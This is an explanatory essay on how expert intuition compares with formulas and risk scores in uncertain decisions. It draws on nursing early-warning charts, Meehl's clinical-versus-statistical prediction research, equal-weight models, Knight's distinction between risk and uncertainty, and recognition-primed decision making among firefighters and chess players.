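# Intuition as a complement to statistical methods in uncertain, complex decisions

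## Intuition, formal models and deep uncertainty

People who make uncertain decisions for a living often have both a number from a statistical method, such as a risk score, credit rating or forecast, and a feeling about the case that they cannot fully explain. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, when sociologists began to study parole decisions, and most have asked which is more accurate. It is harder to test whether the feeling can improve a judgement that already takes the number into account.

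Nurses on hospital wards in England, for example, fill in NHS England's *National Paediatric Early Warning System Observation and Escalation Chart* (2023), which has a version for children aged one to four. They give points for measurements such as breathing rate, oxygen saturation, heart rate and blood pressure, and add them up. Suppose a two-year-old scores 3, which is in the lowest of four bands. The nurse informs the nurse in charge, and somebody checks the child again within the hour. But the nurse at the bedside, who has looked after hundreds of small children, feels that something is wrong and cannot say what. The chart has a box labelled "clinical intuition" for a child who is "just not right" despite a low score. If she thinks the child needs a doctor, she can move the child up a band whatever the score, and a doctor should then come within 30 minutes.

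A false alarm takes a doctor away from another patient, but silence may delay a sick child's care by hours. Whether she should act on her feeling depends on whether it carries information about this child that the score lacks. It may well do. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), the health policy researcher Ziad Obermeyer lists things that clinicians notice and electronic records leave out, such as how patients walk and answer questions. But her unease may also come from a long night shift, or from the same fast pulse that has already raised the child's score, in which case acting on it only adds error.

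Real cases of this kind are poor evidence of how well intuition works. In *Intuition and evidence*, the British doctor Trisha Greenhalgh (2002) describes a home visit to a 58-year-old man with abdominal pain and an almost unremarkable examination. She sent him to hospital because he was on long-term steroids, and that night she told her husband that she had seen a man who was going to die. He died four days later of a twisted bowel, after normal blood tests and a normal observation chart throughout. Doctors remember such a case for decades, but nobody writes up the patients who gave a doctor the same feeling and went home well, so we cannot tell how reliable the feeling is.

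### Intuition and gut feeling

An intuition is a judgement that comes to mind quickly, without deliberate reasoning or full awareness of the cues behind it. A cue is an observable feature of a case that helps predict the outcome, such as the colour of a child's skin or a founder's vague answer to a question about costs.

Definitions in the literature differ on whether an intuition must rest on experience, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has taken both positions. *Gut Feelings* (Gigerenzer, 2008) requires only that a judgement appear quickly, be strong enough to act upon, and come from a process the person is not fully aware of. *We Know More Than We Can Tell* (Gigerenzer, 2023) adds "long experience" as a condition. The earlier definition is more useful for finding out when intuitions are good, because the later one excludes beginners' hunches and comes close to making intuitions good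 by definition.

The word "expert" can mislead in the same way. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, reserve it for people whose knowledge of a field leads to reproducibly superior performance. In ordinary speech, an expert is anyone with long practice and a reputation, and experts in this ordinary sense are the ones whose feelings need testing.

Someone who cannot identify every cue behind an intuition may still be aware of some. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (2015), a review of hospital studies, grouped the sources of nurses' worry under ten headings. Most are things a nurse could point to, such as a change in breathing or new agitation, but one is "knowing without a rationale". Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) summarizes the leading psychological account of how such knowledge is possible,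 Herbert Simon's, which describes intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory.

A gut feeling is an intuition that a person experiences more as a feeling, such as unease or attraction, than as a thought. Some definitions include feeling in every intuition. *Exploring intuition and its role in managerial decision making* (Dane and Pratt, 2007) describes intuitions as "affectively charged judgments". That seems too narrow, since a chess master may see a good move at once and feel very little about it.

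Family doctors have described gut feelings with some precision. Stolper, Van Royen and colleagues (2009), in *Consensus on gut feelings in general practice*, put draft statements to 27 Dutch and Belgian GPs over four rounds and kept those that at least 70% firmly endorsed. The panel settled on two feelings. A *sense of alarm* is unease about a possible bad outcome although specific indications are lacking ("there's something wrong here"). A *sense of reassurance* is a secure feeling about how to manage the patient and how the problem will develop, even if the diagnosis is uncertain ("everything fits in"). The doctors never agreed on a single definition for both. In the team's earlier focus groups, reported in *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice*, participants often felt the alarm physically, in the abdomen or the heart.

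Several other states of mind are easy to confuse with intuition. Someone who *guesses* has no view of the case. A person who calls heads, for example, does not believe that heads is more likely. *Wishful thinking* produces a view that may feel exactly like an intuition, but it comes from what the person wants. A nurse who longs for a quiet night may feel that a child looks fine. If her impression would change with her workload while the child stayed the same, it reflects her workload rather than the child's condition.

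*Emotion* is a broader term than gut feelings. Irritation after a bad night and pity for a patient are both emotions, but neither is a judgement about what will happen. Stolper and colleagues told their panel to leave empathy out for this reason, and several of the doctors objected. They may have had a point, because a doctor who feels for a patient might look more closely, though the information would still come from looking.

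A *rule of thumb* that someone applies consciously is not an intuition either, however quick and crude it is. The children's chart tells nurses to think of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, when a child's temperature is below 36°C or at least 38°C. A nurse who follows that advice can state the rule. The same rule could be an intuition for someone who was not fully aware of using it. Gigerenzer's example is baseball outfielders, who run to a fly ball by a simple method that they do not fully know they are using. Once researchers had worked out the method, coaches could teach it to beginners as an explicit instruction.

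Not every clash between a person and a system involves intuition. Scientific American reports on Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada whose hospital's software flagged an elderly woman for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. He refused because he had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and knew that failing kidneys might not cope with the volume. Hart could explain his reason to the doctor who stepped in. In the same article, Melissa Beebe, a nurse in California, describes something closer to intuition: "I don't feel right about this patient", perhaps only because of how the skin looks.

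Philosophers use "intuition" in yet another sense. Most people find it obvious that a man who reads the correct time off a stopped clock does not *know* what time it is, and philosophers call that reaction an intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such reactions as distinct from everyday hunches and cites David Lewis's view that they "are simply opinions". Earlier philosophers such as Descartes and Kant, as Gigerenzer recounts, looked to intuition for certainty beyond experience. No later event will show whether the man with the stopped clock had knowledge, whereas a nurse's unease is an uncertain inference about a fact that usually becomes plain within a day or two.

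### Formal models, and the two jobs in a prediction

A formal model is any explicit procedure that always gives the same output for the same inputs. Examples include the children's chart, a surgeon's checklist, a regression equation and a trained machine-learning system that scores X-rays. A chatbot that varies its answers at random qualifies only if its operator switches the randomness off.

A formal model need not be statistical. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) rereads psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* and separates *mechanical* rules from *actuarial* ones. A mechanical rule is any well-defined, step-by-step process for turning data into a decision. For example, an income test for a tax credit is a mechanical rule, though it doesn't forecast anything. Actuarial rules are mechanical rules that use the rates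 of past events, as an insurer's tables do.

Meehl also insisted on separating the kind of data from the way of combining it. Every prediction requires collecting the facts of the case and combining them into a judgement. *Mechanical prediction* means combining the facts by a fixed rule, while *clinical prediction* means combining them in a person's head. The term "clinical" applies in any profession, including loan officers and talent scouts as well as doctors.

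Neither term describes how the data were collected. A nurse who scores a child's breathing on the NHS England chart must observe the child and judge whether the distress is mild (flaring nostrils), moderate (a bobbing head) or severe (grunting, exhaustion). That judgment takes a trained eye. She then converts her observations into points and adds them up. The prediction is mechanical, although human perception supplied part of the data.

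A person may be good at noticing cues but poor at weighing them. An experienced nurse might spot a faint mottling of the skin that her colleagues miss, then give it great weight one day and hardly any the next. It would be sensible to record what she sees and use a rule to weigh it. Even a feeling can be recorded as data. *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* (Langkjaer, Bove and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the adult early warning score, tried in some Danish hospitals, in which nurses may add up to six points or subtract up to four based on their own assessment. One nurse in the study's focus groups explained that without such an entry, when she calls a doctor about an unstable patient, the doctor asks for the score, and if it is only 2 the case "does not sound as dangerous".

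### Risk and deep uncertainty

When we use a model based on past rates, we assume that the present case resembles past ones. How safe that assumption is depends on the kind of ignorance involved. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between chances we can calculate, as with dice, chances we can estimate by counting similar cases, and situations with no similar cases to count. A champagne producer, for example, knows that a nearly constant share of bottles will burst and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory has no set of similar decisions to count, but he still forms an estimate and acts on it.

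Knight used *risk* for situations in which people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and *uncertainty* for all others. Later writers often use the term *deep uncertainty* to distinguish these other situations from everyday doubt. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know the probabilities, or cannot even list the possible outcomes. Most real decisions fall between risk and deep uncertainty. Recht puts blackjack at the risk end and surgery on a novel condition at the other.

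Three decades after Knight, the statistician Leonard Savage addressed the same difficulty in the theory of choice. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he imagined a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Three actions and two possible states of the egg give six possible results, which the cook can list and compare. Savage called such a setting a *small world*. His theory of rational choice suited small worlds, and he said plainly that nobody could plan even a picnic by listing every possibility in advance. Later authors call settings where no one can list everything relevant *large worlds*.

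A formal model always describes a small world. The children's chart has a fixed set of entries and four bands, while the ward is a large world in which a child may have swallowed something that no one has thought of. Intuition does not necessarily work where the model stops, because it draws on experience, which is also a record of past cases. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, whom Recht quotes, made a related point in 1952 when he argued that if every patient were truly unique, doctors would have nothing to learn from, just as statisticians would have nothing to count. Experience helps only to the extent that cues and outcomes are related in a stable way, a property of a field that psychologists call its validity.

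Uncertainty, complexity and novelty often arrive together, and people tend to use the words interchangeably. They are separate things:

- *Uncertainty without complexity:* the price of copper in twenty years, an example of Keynes's. It is a single number, and no one has a sound basis for putting probabilities on it.
- *Complexity without uncertainty about the rules:* chess. Both players see the whole board and know every legal move, but the possible continuations run far beyond what anyone can search.
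- *Novelty without deep uncertainty:* a card game that somebody invented this morning. Nobody has ever played it, and a mathematician can still work out the odds from the deck.

A new company in a new market faces all three at once, but their remedies differ. For example, more computing power helps with choosing a chess move but does little to help predict the price of copper.

### Measures of accuracy

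Researchers need a few simple statistics to tell whether a feeling is informative. In a hypothetical study, nurses on several wards record whether they are worried about each of 1,000 children, and researchers later check which children deteriorated.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse worried | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| Nurse not worried | 8 | 931 | 939 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

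The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurs in the relevant group, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. *Sensitivity* is the share of deteriorating children the nurses worried about, 12 of 20, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of the other children they did not worry about, 931 of 980, or 95%. Worrying about more children can raise sensitivity but lower specificity. A nurse who worries about every child has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

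At the bedside, it matters more how many worries turn out to be justified. Here 12 of 61 were, or about 20%. Most of the alarms were false, but a nurse's worry still raised the estimated chance that a child would deteriorate from 2% to 20%. The 20% depends heavily on the base rate. If the same nurses, with the same sensitivity and specificity, saw 10,000 children of whom only 10 were seriously ill, they would worry about 6 of the 10 and about 500 healthy children, so only about 1% of their worries would be justified. The outcomes that doctors most fear missing can be rarer still. Greenhalgh describes a GP in Cardiff who recognised meningitis from two vague symptoms that a mother reported by telephone, and estimates his hit rate at one in 96,000 consultations.

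*Calibration* is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often that person turns out to be right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, it rains nine times in ten. If it rains only seven times in ten, the forecaster is overconfident. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

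*Correlation*, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to +1. For example, an interviewer ranks five applicants 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a year later their manager ranks the same people 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. The calculation multiplies each person's distance from the average rank of 3 on one list by their distance on the other, then adds the products, which gives 8. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances, here √(10 × 10) = 10, gives *r* = 0.8.

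Correlations in real selection decisions are usually much lower, but even low ones can matter. If half of all applicants would succeed and the interviewer approves half, a correlation of 0.3 between approval and success means that 65 of every 100 approved applicants would succeed, compared with 35 of every 100 rejected ones. A correlation alone does not show where the information came from. A nurse's worry may correlate well with what happens to the child and still add nothing to the score, because the worry and the score may both result from the same racing pulse.

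## Why formulas usually beat experts who see the same facts

Many studies have compared experts' judgments with a formula's predictions for the same cases and counted which was right more often. The formula usually does at least as well, even when the expert has seen all the data the formula uses. This is the main reason to doubt that a feeling about a case should count for much.

The sociologist Ernest Burgess published the earliest known comparison in 1928. He worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which men would reoffend after release. He listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, scored each as 1 if favourable and 0 if not, and added up the scores. According to Recht, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

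Recht gives figures for two of the prison psychiatrists who judged the same men. They were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted that a man would keep his parole, but only 30% and 51% of the time when they predicted that he would break it. Burgess, who simply checked for at least ten favourable factors, was right 86% of the time when he predicted success and 51% when he predicted failure. He also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many undecided. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) count three psychiatrists and describe them as slightly better than Burgess's tally at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure.

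In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two methods. Once later critics had corrected a statistical error in one study, clinical prediction was not clearly better in any of them. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading their files and interviewing them. An equation with two inputs, school grades and an aptitude test score, did as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

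A 1941 study shows that formulas don't need better data to beat experts. Psychiatrists predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and a researcher did the same by adding up 30 ratings. Many of the ratings were psychiatrists' own impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The sum was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%.

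### The evidence since Meehl

William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour in a meta-analysis. Mechanical prediction, which uses a formula, was more accurate in 63 studies, clinical prediction was more accurate in 8, and the two were nearly tied in 65. The researchers counted a study as a near tie if the gap was smaller than that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies the clinicians had all of the formula's data and more, and they never had less. Their training and experience made little difference.

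The eight studies in which clinicians did better than the formulas came from different fields and professions, and Grove and Meehl found no obvious feature that the studies shared. They attributed the results to chance and to useful information that the clinicians often had and the formulas lacked. But clinicians also had extra information in most of the other studies, where they did no better than the formulas.

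Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found much the same for mental health practitioners. Recht reports that statistical methods did better on 52% of the 48 predictions they compared, the two were about equal on 38%, and the clinicians did better on 10%.

A newer meta-analysis, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), pooled 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. It calculated how well each method's predictions correlated with later outcomes.

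| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

In the earlier example of an interviewer who approves half of the applicants, a correlation of 0.44 would mean that 72 of every 100 approved applicants succeed, and a correlation of 0.28 would mean that 64 do. The formulas' advantage is less certain than the table suggests, because some formulas were tested on the same people they had been fitted to. Under the strictest correction for this, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it did not reverse. Experts also occasionally predicted better than the formula. In one study, among 38 students, teachers' ratings correlated 0.74 with later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

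The evidence from medical diagnosis is more even. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, collected 31 studies in which doctors and a statistical rule assessed the same patients for conditions such as appendicitis, a broken ankle or a blood clot in the lung. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, doctors and rules missed a similar share of cases, and in nine of those 36 the rule also raised fewer false alarms. In eight others the rule missed more cases, and it raised fewer false alarms in only two of those eight.

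Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences between doctors and rules came from their thresholds for flagging a patient. In a study of 8,138 emergency patients, doctors caught 71% of lung clots and correctly cleared 69% of the other patients. A rule with a very low threshold caught 96% of the clots but cleared only 25% of the others. The better choice depends on how much worse a missed clot is than an unnecessary scan. Most of the 31 studies in the review had weaknesses, and the doctors had examined the patients, so they could use information the rules didn't. Even so, the review is a good reason not to assume that any published rule will outperform a doctor at the bedside.

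### How experts lose accuracy

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) found a way to separate inconsistency from poor weighting. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation that gave each score a fixed weight and added up the results to predict that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' diagnoses to fit it.

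He then found that the psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, while the equations that imitated them averaged 0.31. Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that 26 of the 29 psychologists did worse than their own equation.

Inconsistency explains the difference. An equation gives the same answer for the same profile every time, but a person who is tired, bored or distracted does not. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average reached 0.35, and an equation fitted to it did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random variation, so an equation could not improve on it.

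Goldberg also used a formula from earlier research that divides a judge's accuracy, *r*, into parts:

*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *R*ₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scores, which was 0.46. *G* measures how closely the psychologist's own weighted sum agrees with the best one (0.68 on average), and *R*ₛ measures how closely the psychologist's judgments follow their own sum (0.77). *C* measures whether departures from that sum reflect anything true that the best sum misses (0.08). With these values, the psychologist's weighted sum contributes 0.24 to their accuracy and the departures contribute 0.05. A psychologist who never departed from their own sum would lose that 0.05, but the sum's contribution would rise to 0.31. The departures contained some insight, but too little to make up for the noise they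 added.

*Poor weighting* lowered these psychologists' accuracy more than inconsistency did. Perfect consistency would have raised their accuracy only to 0.31, while a simple formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others reached 0.44. The best of the 29 psychologists reached 0.39. Kuncel and colleagues suspect that assessors in hiring give too much weight to striking features of a candidate, such as demeanour, that have little to do with later performance.

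*Neglect of base rates* is a separate error. A table of past outcomes includes the base rate automatically, but a person who asks only how much a case looks like trouble can easily forget it. A nurse who moved from a hospital ward to a clinic where serious illness is much rarer, and trusted her worries as much as before, would greatly overestimate the danger. This error does not explain why Goldberg's psychologists did worse than the formula, because he had them all spread their ratings over the same fixed scale, and a correlation is not affected by whether someone's estimates are too high overall.

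Weak cues are hard to learn from experience. Suppose that 20% of parolees without some feature reoffend, and 24% of those with it. A parole officer who has followed 100 of each should see 20 and 24 reoffend, but chance often shifts the difference by six or more in either direction, so she may see no difference or even the opposite one. A researcher with 10,000 of each would find a gap of about 400, far more than chance would produce. Several such cues together can improve a forecast a good deal, but feedback may not be enough to teach them. Grove and Meehl describe an experiment in which Goldberg told judges the right answer after each of 861 judgements, and the judges still did not come close to matching a formula with four equally weighted inputs.

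### Equal weights

Although people weight cues badly, a formula's exact weights often matter little. Dawes and Corrigan took data from several earlier studies and gave the cues random weights. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that good school grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried putting all the cues on the same scale and weighting them equally. The table shows the correlations with the actual outcomes.

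| Prediction | Judges | Equations fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

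Random weights did about as well as the equations fitted to the judges, or better, so Goldberg's result is weak evidence that such an equation captures an expert's wisdom. The useful knowledge seems to be which cues to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and experts are usually good at judging both. As Dawes puts it, people are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it.

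Equal weights work well because sums with different weights tend to rank people in a similar order. For two unrelated cues X and Y on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. Regression finds the weights that best fit past cases, but in a small sample those weights partly reflect chance. Dawes suggests having at least 15 or 20 cases per cue before preferring regression to equal weights.

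Equal weights on all 11 scores did much worse than regression on the psychiatric profiles, so choosing the cues well still matters. The table's figure of 0.19 comes from an admissions committee's ratings of only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted. Their ratings were probably all fairly high, so the figure understates how well the committee could tell strong applicants from weak ones.

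### Recht's argument

These errors explain why people fall short of a good formula. Recht argues that people could hardly have won anyway, given how Meehl set up the comparison. His argument has four premises:

1. The question has a small set of possible answers, such as whether a parolee will reoffend.
2. The expert and the statistical rule use the same fixed data, in a form that a machine can read.
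3. A scoring method chosen in advance gives each prediction a number, and only the average over all cases counts.
4. Future cases resemble past ones.

Suppose that 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them relapse. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a relapse and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives every patient the probability *p* has an average score of 0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*². This is lowest, at 0.21, when *p* is 0.3, the actual relapse rate. A doctor who says 50% for half of the patients and 10% for the rest, without any relation to who relapses, scores 0.25.

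The same reasoning applies to every group of patients with identical records. A different scoring method may change the best prediction, but that prediction still depends only on the method and the group's relapse rate. If future patients resemble past ones, a statistician can estimate that rate by counting. Recht calls this *metrical determinism* because the choice of scoring method determines the best procedure.

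Now suppose that the doctor's estimates reflect real differences in risk. She gives 50 patients a 50% chance of relapse and the other 50 a 10% chance, and 25 of the first group and five of the second relapse. Her average score is 0.17, better than the rule's 0.21. This is consistent with the proof because she has noticed a difference between patients with identical records, so she has information that the rule lacks.

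The proof also concerns the best possible rule, and a real formula may fall well short of it. As Grove and Meehl point out, ten yes-or-no cues make 1,024 possible combinations, many of which will have few or no past cases. Recht himself lists missing data and uninformative cues among the things that can spoil a formula. We still need the empirical studies to know whether a particular formula is better than a particular group of experts.

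### Novel and open-ended decisions

Most of these premises do not hold for a founder deciding what to build or a surgeon facing a condition that nobody has described. Meehl himself thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Defenders of formulas reply that choosing any action involves predicting its effects. Grove and Meehl make this argument to therapists who say they want to change behaviour rather than predict it. Their argument holds once somebody has listed the possible actions, but a formula for comparing actions does not help anyone think of them.

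A formula can be useful even when there are no past outcomes to learn from. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet for stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. They gave the three ratings equal weight and found a bullet that was more effective and less harmful than the standard one. The city council accepted it. Dawes admits in a footnote that any set of weights would have picked one of the same eight bullets, because every other bullet was inferior to one of them. The main benefit probably came from asking the policymakers and the ballistics experts separate questions.

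Many people also object that the important facts about a case are not numbers. Grove and Meehl answered in 1996 that anything in a document can be coded, including the adjectives in a nurse's notes. Their reply is stronger now that language models can process whole health records, but it does not cover facts that nobody writes down.

In a new field, the hardest premise to defend is that the future resembles the past. Grove and Meehl reply that change makes an expert's experience out of date too. Kuncel and colleagues add that a weighted sum remains useful unless a cue that used to count in someone's favour starts to count against them, and they know of no study in which this happened. Recht is less confident, citing evidence that statistical rules lose accuracy quickly without maintenance, while hospitals may leave a risk score unchanged for decades. He thinks neither the expert nor the statistician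 can predict reliably if new cases are completely unlike old ones.

Grove and Meehl argue that averages matter even for a decision someone makes only once, which some critics deny. They describe a prisoner who must play Russian roulette and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. He would be foolish to ignore the odds just because he will play only once. This is convincing when we know the odds, but a founder in a new market does not know them. The argument also depends on an agreed definition of a good result. Recht notes that doctors and judges often consider benefits to a person that the scoring method leaves out.

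Dawes complains that critics keep imagining better judges or longer-term outcomes that would favour intuition, but that in 25 years they had not produced an example. He calls this an argument from a vacuum. The complaint is fair for parole, admissions and other repeated decisions, where critics could have run a study to look for one. Such a study is hardly possible for one-off decisions, so the lack of examples there is much weaker evidence against intuition.

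### What an expert may still know

Nearly all of these studies compare the accuracy of the expert alone with that of the formula alone. An expert can lose that comparison and still know something that the formula lacks. For job performance, the averages are 0.44 for the formula and 0.28 for the expert. If their predictions were uncorrelated, the best weighted combination of the two would reach 0.52. If their predictions had a correlation of 0.64, the combination would do no better than the formula. We can't tell from the two averages which case is closer to the truth. That would take a different kind of test.

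Kuncel and colleagues cite a research review in which judges' departures from a weighted sum usually added little or nothing. An expert may still know a rare and decisive fact. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but the expert knows he has a broken leg. Grove and Meehl allow that experts may be right about such exceptions and still be less accurate than the formula overall, because they make so many ordinary errors in other cases.

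Experts can notice useful information and then lose it when they combine it in their heads. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn found this in a 1972 study that Dawes describes. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all of whom later died. The doctors recorded specific features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival time when Einhorn combined them in an equation.

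## How expert intuition works

The doctors in Einhorn's study could see the features of a biopsy that predicted survival, although they used those features poorly in their overall ratings. Most research on how experts work is about this ability to see what matters. According to the leading account, an expert's intuition is an ordinary act of memory.

### Intuition as recognition

In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Simon writes that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." On his account, the situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information is the answer. His example is an imagined woman whose friends regard her as an expert cook. When one of them asks how long a dish should stay in the oven, she answers promptly, then adds that she has no rules for such things and goes by experience.

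We do the same when we spot a friend in a crowd. We know at once who it is and can recall what we know about them. But we don't know which features we recognized, and we couldn't describe the face well enough for a stranger to pick it out.

Simon thought that a computer program could work in the same way. Its basic unit is an instruction of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". In a simple model of a doctor, certain symptoms call up a diagnosis or a further test, and the diagnosis then calls up a prognosis and possible treatments. He compared the full set of instructions to an indexed encyclopedia. If such a program gives expert answers, recognition is enough to produce them, though human experts might reach them another way.

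Such a program is a formal model. If Simon is right, an expert's intuition is the output of a very large set of rules that the expert cannot list. It can add information to a risk score when those rules respond to cues the score leaves out.

On this account, the stored answer may be wrong. Suppose that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents. It actually costs 5 cents, because if it cost 10, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Kahneman and Klein report that about half of the students at top American universities get this wrong, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. They argue that wrong intuitions also come from memory, and that people can't tell them from right ones by how they feel.

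### Chess players

The idea of intuition as recognition grew out of research on chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared grandmasters with weaker players. Kahneman and Klein report that the grandmasters usually found the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often never considered the best move. Careful calculation doesn't help a player choose a move he hasn't considered.

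William Chase and Herbert Simon concluded in 1973 that skill at chess is largely perceptual. They estimated that a master can immediately recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, and that it takes about 10,000 hours of practice to reach that level.

If chess skill relies mostly on recognition, a strong player should remain strong with very little time to think. Simon notes that masters playing many weaker opponents at once move quickly and barely look ahead, yet he judges their play "only a little weaker" than in a tournament. A similar estimate on the website Farnam Street is that a grandmaster who has to play very fast will almost always still play at master level or better.

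Neither source gives figures, and a player with a few seconds per move can still calculate a little. Weaker opponents may also fail to punish a poor move, so a master's wins against them are weak evidence of good fast play. Both observations still suggest that recognition provides most of a master's strength and analysis adds the rest. The drop from grandmaster to master is large enough that a player with time to analyse should use it.

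### Fireground commanders

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and his team, working under a US Army contract, studied how firefighters make decisions within seconds. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes their interviews with 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer recounted a difficult incident, and the interviewers then reviewed it with him step by step. Across 32 incidents they identified 156 points at which the officer could have done something else.

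The commanders rarely compared options, and most did not feel that they had made decisions. The researchers had expected them to compare just two options at a time, and had considered this a radical hypothesis. At 127 of the 156 decision points, the commanders recognized a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. They weighed options against each other at 18 points and had to work out a new one at 11. They estimated that 132 of the decisions took less than a minute each.

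From these interviews the researchers built the *recognition-primed decision model*, which has four steps:

1. *Recognize the situation.* The commander matches the scene to a type of incident he knows. The match tells him what to aim for, which cues to watch and what should happen next.
2. *Bring up one option.* The usual response to that type of incident comes to mind first.
3. *Simulate it.* If there is time, he imagines carrying out the plan in this particular place and looks for problems.
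4. *Act, adjust or move on.* He gives the order if the plan seems to work, changes it if it nearly works, and otherwise turns to the next option.

In one incident, a woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, semi-conscious and face down, on the metal supports of a sign. Two firefighters had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs. The commander first thought of a Kingsley harness, the standard equipment. It fastens from the front, and when he imagined turning her over, he realized this would endanger her and his crew. Fastening it from behind would have strained her back. He then considered another standard device, the Howd strap, but it had the same problem, and he could not think of a way to adapt it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. After rejecting these three ideas in less than a minute, he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves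 to a ladder, which has a single buckle and goes on easily from behind.

The woman slipped through the belt because it was designed to fit over a firefighter's thick coat. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander later realized that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. People who consider one option at a time find a workable plan quickly, but they stop at the first one that seems good enough and may never think of a better one.

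Only the first two steps are intuition in the sense used here. Kahneman and Klein describe the simulation as deliberate, and this commander could say exactly why he had rejected the harness. When experienced people decide quickly and well, fast reasoning may be partly responsible.

Some cues that commanders used were almost impossible to put into words. At a fire in a plastics factory, firefighters on the roof reported that it felt spongy. The commander went up, felt it for himself and ordered everyone off. According to Klein and colleagues, any roof can feel spongy to a beginner, and people learn the difference only by walking on both kinds. A checklist could ask whether the roof is spongy, but only an experienced firefighter could answer.

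### Nurses in neonatal intensive care

The best-known example of researchers identifying the cues behind expert intuition comes from newborn intensive care. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter of nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. When the researchers asked about particular babies, the nurses described a range of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in any nursing or medical publication. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme.

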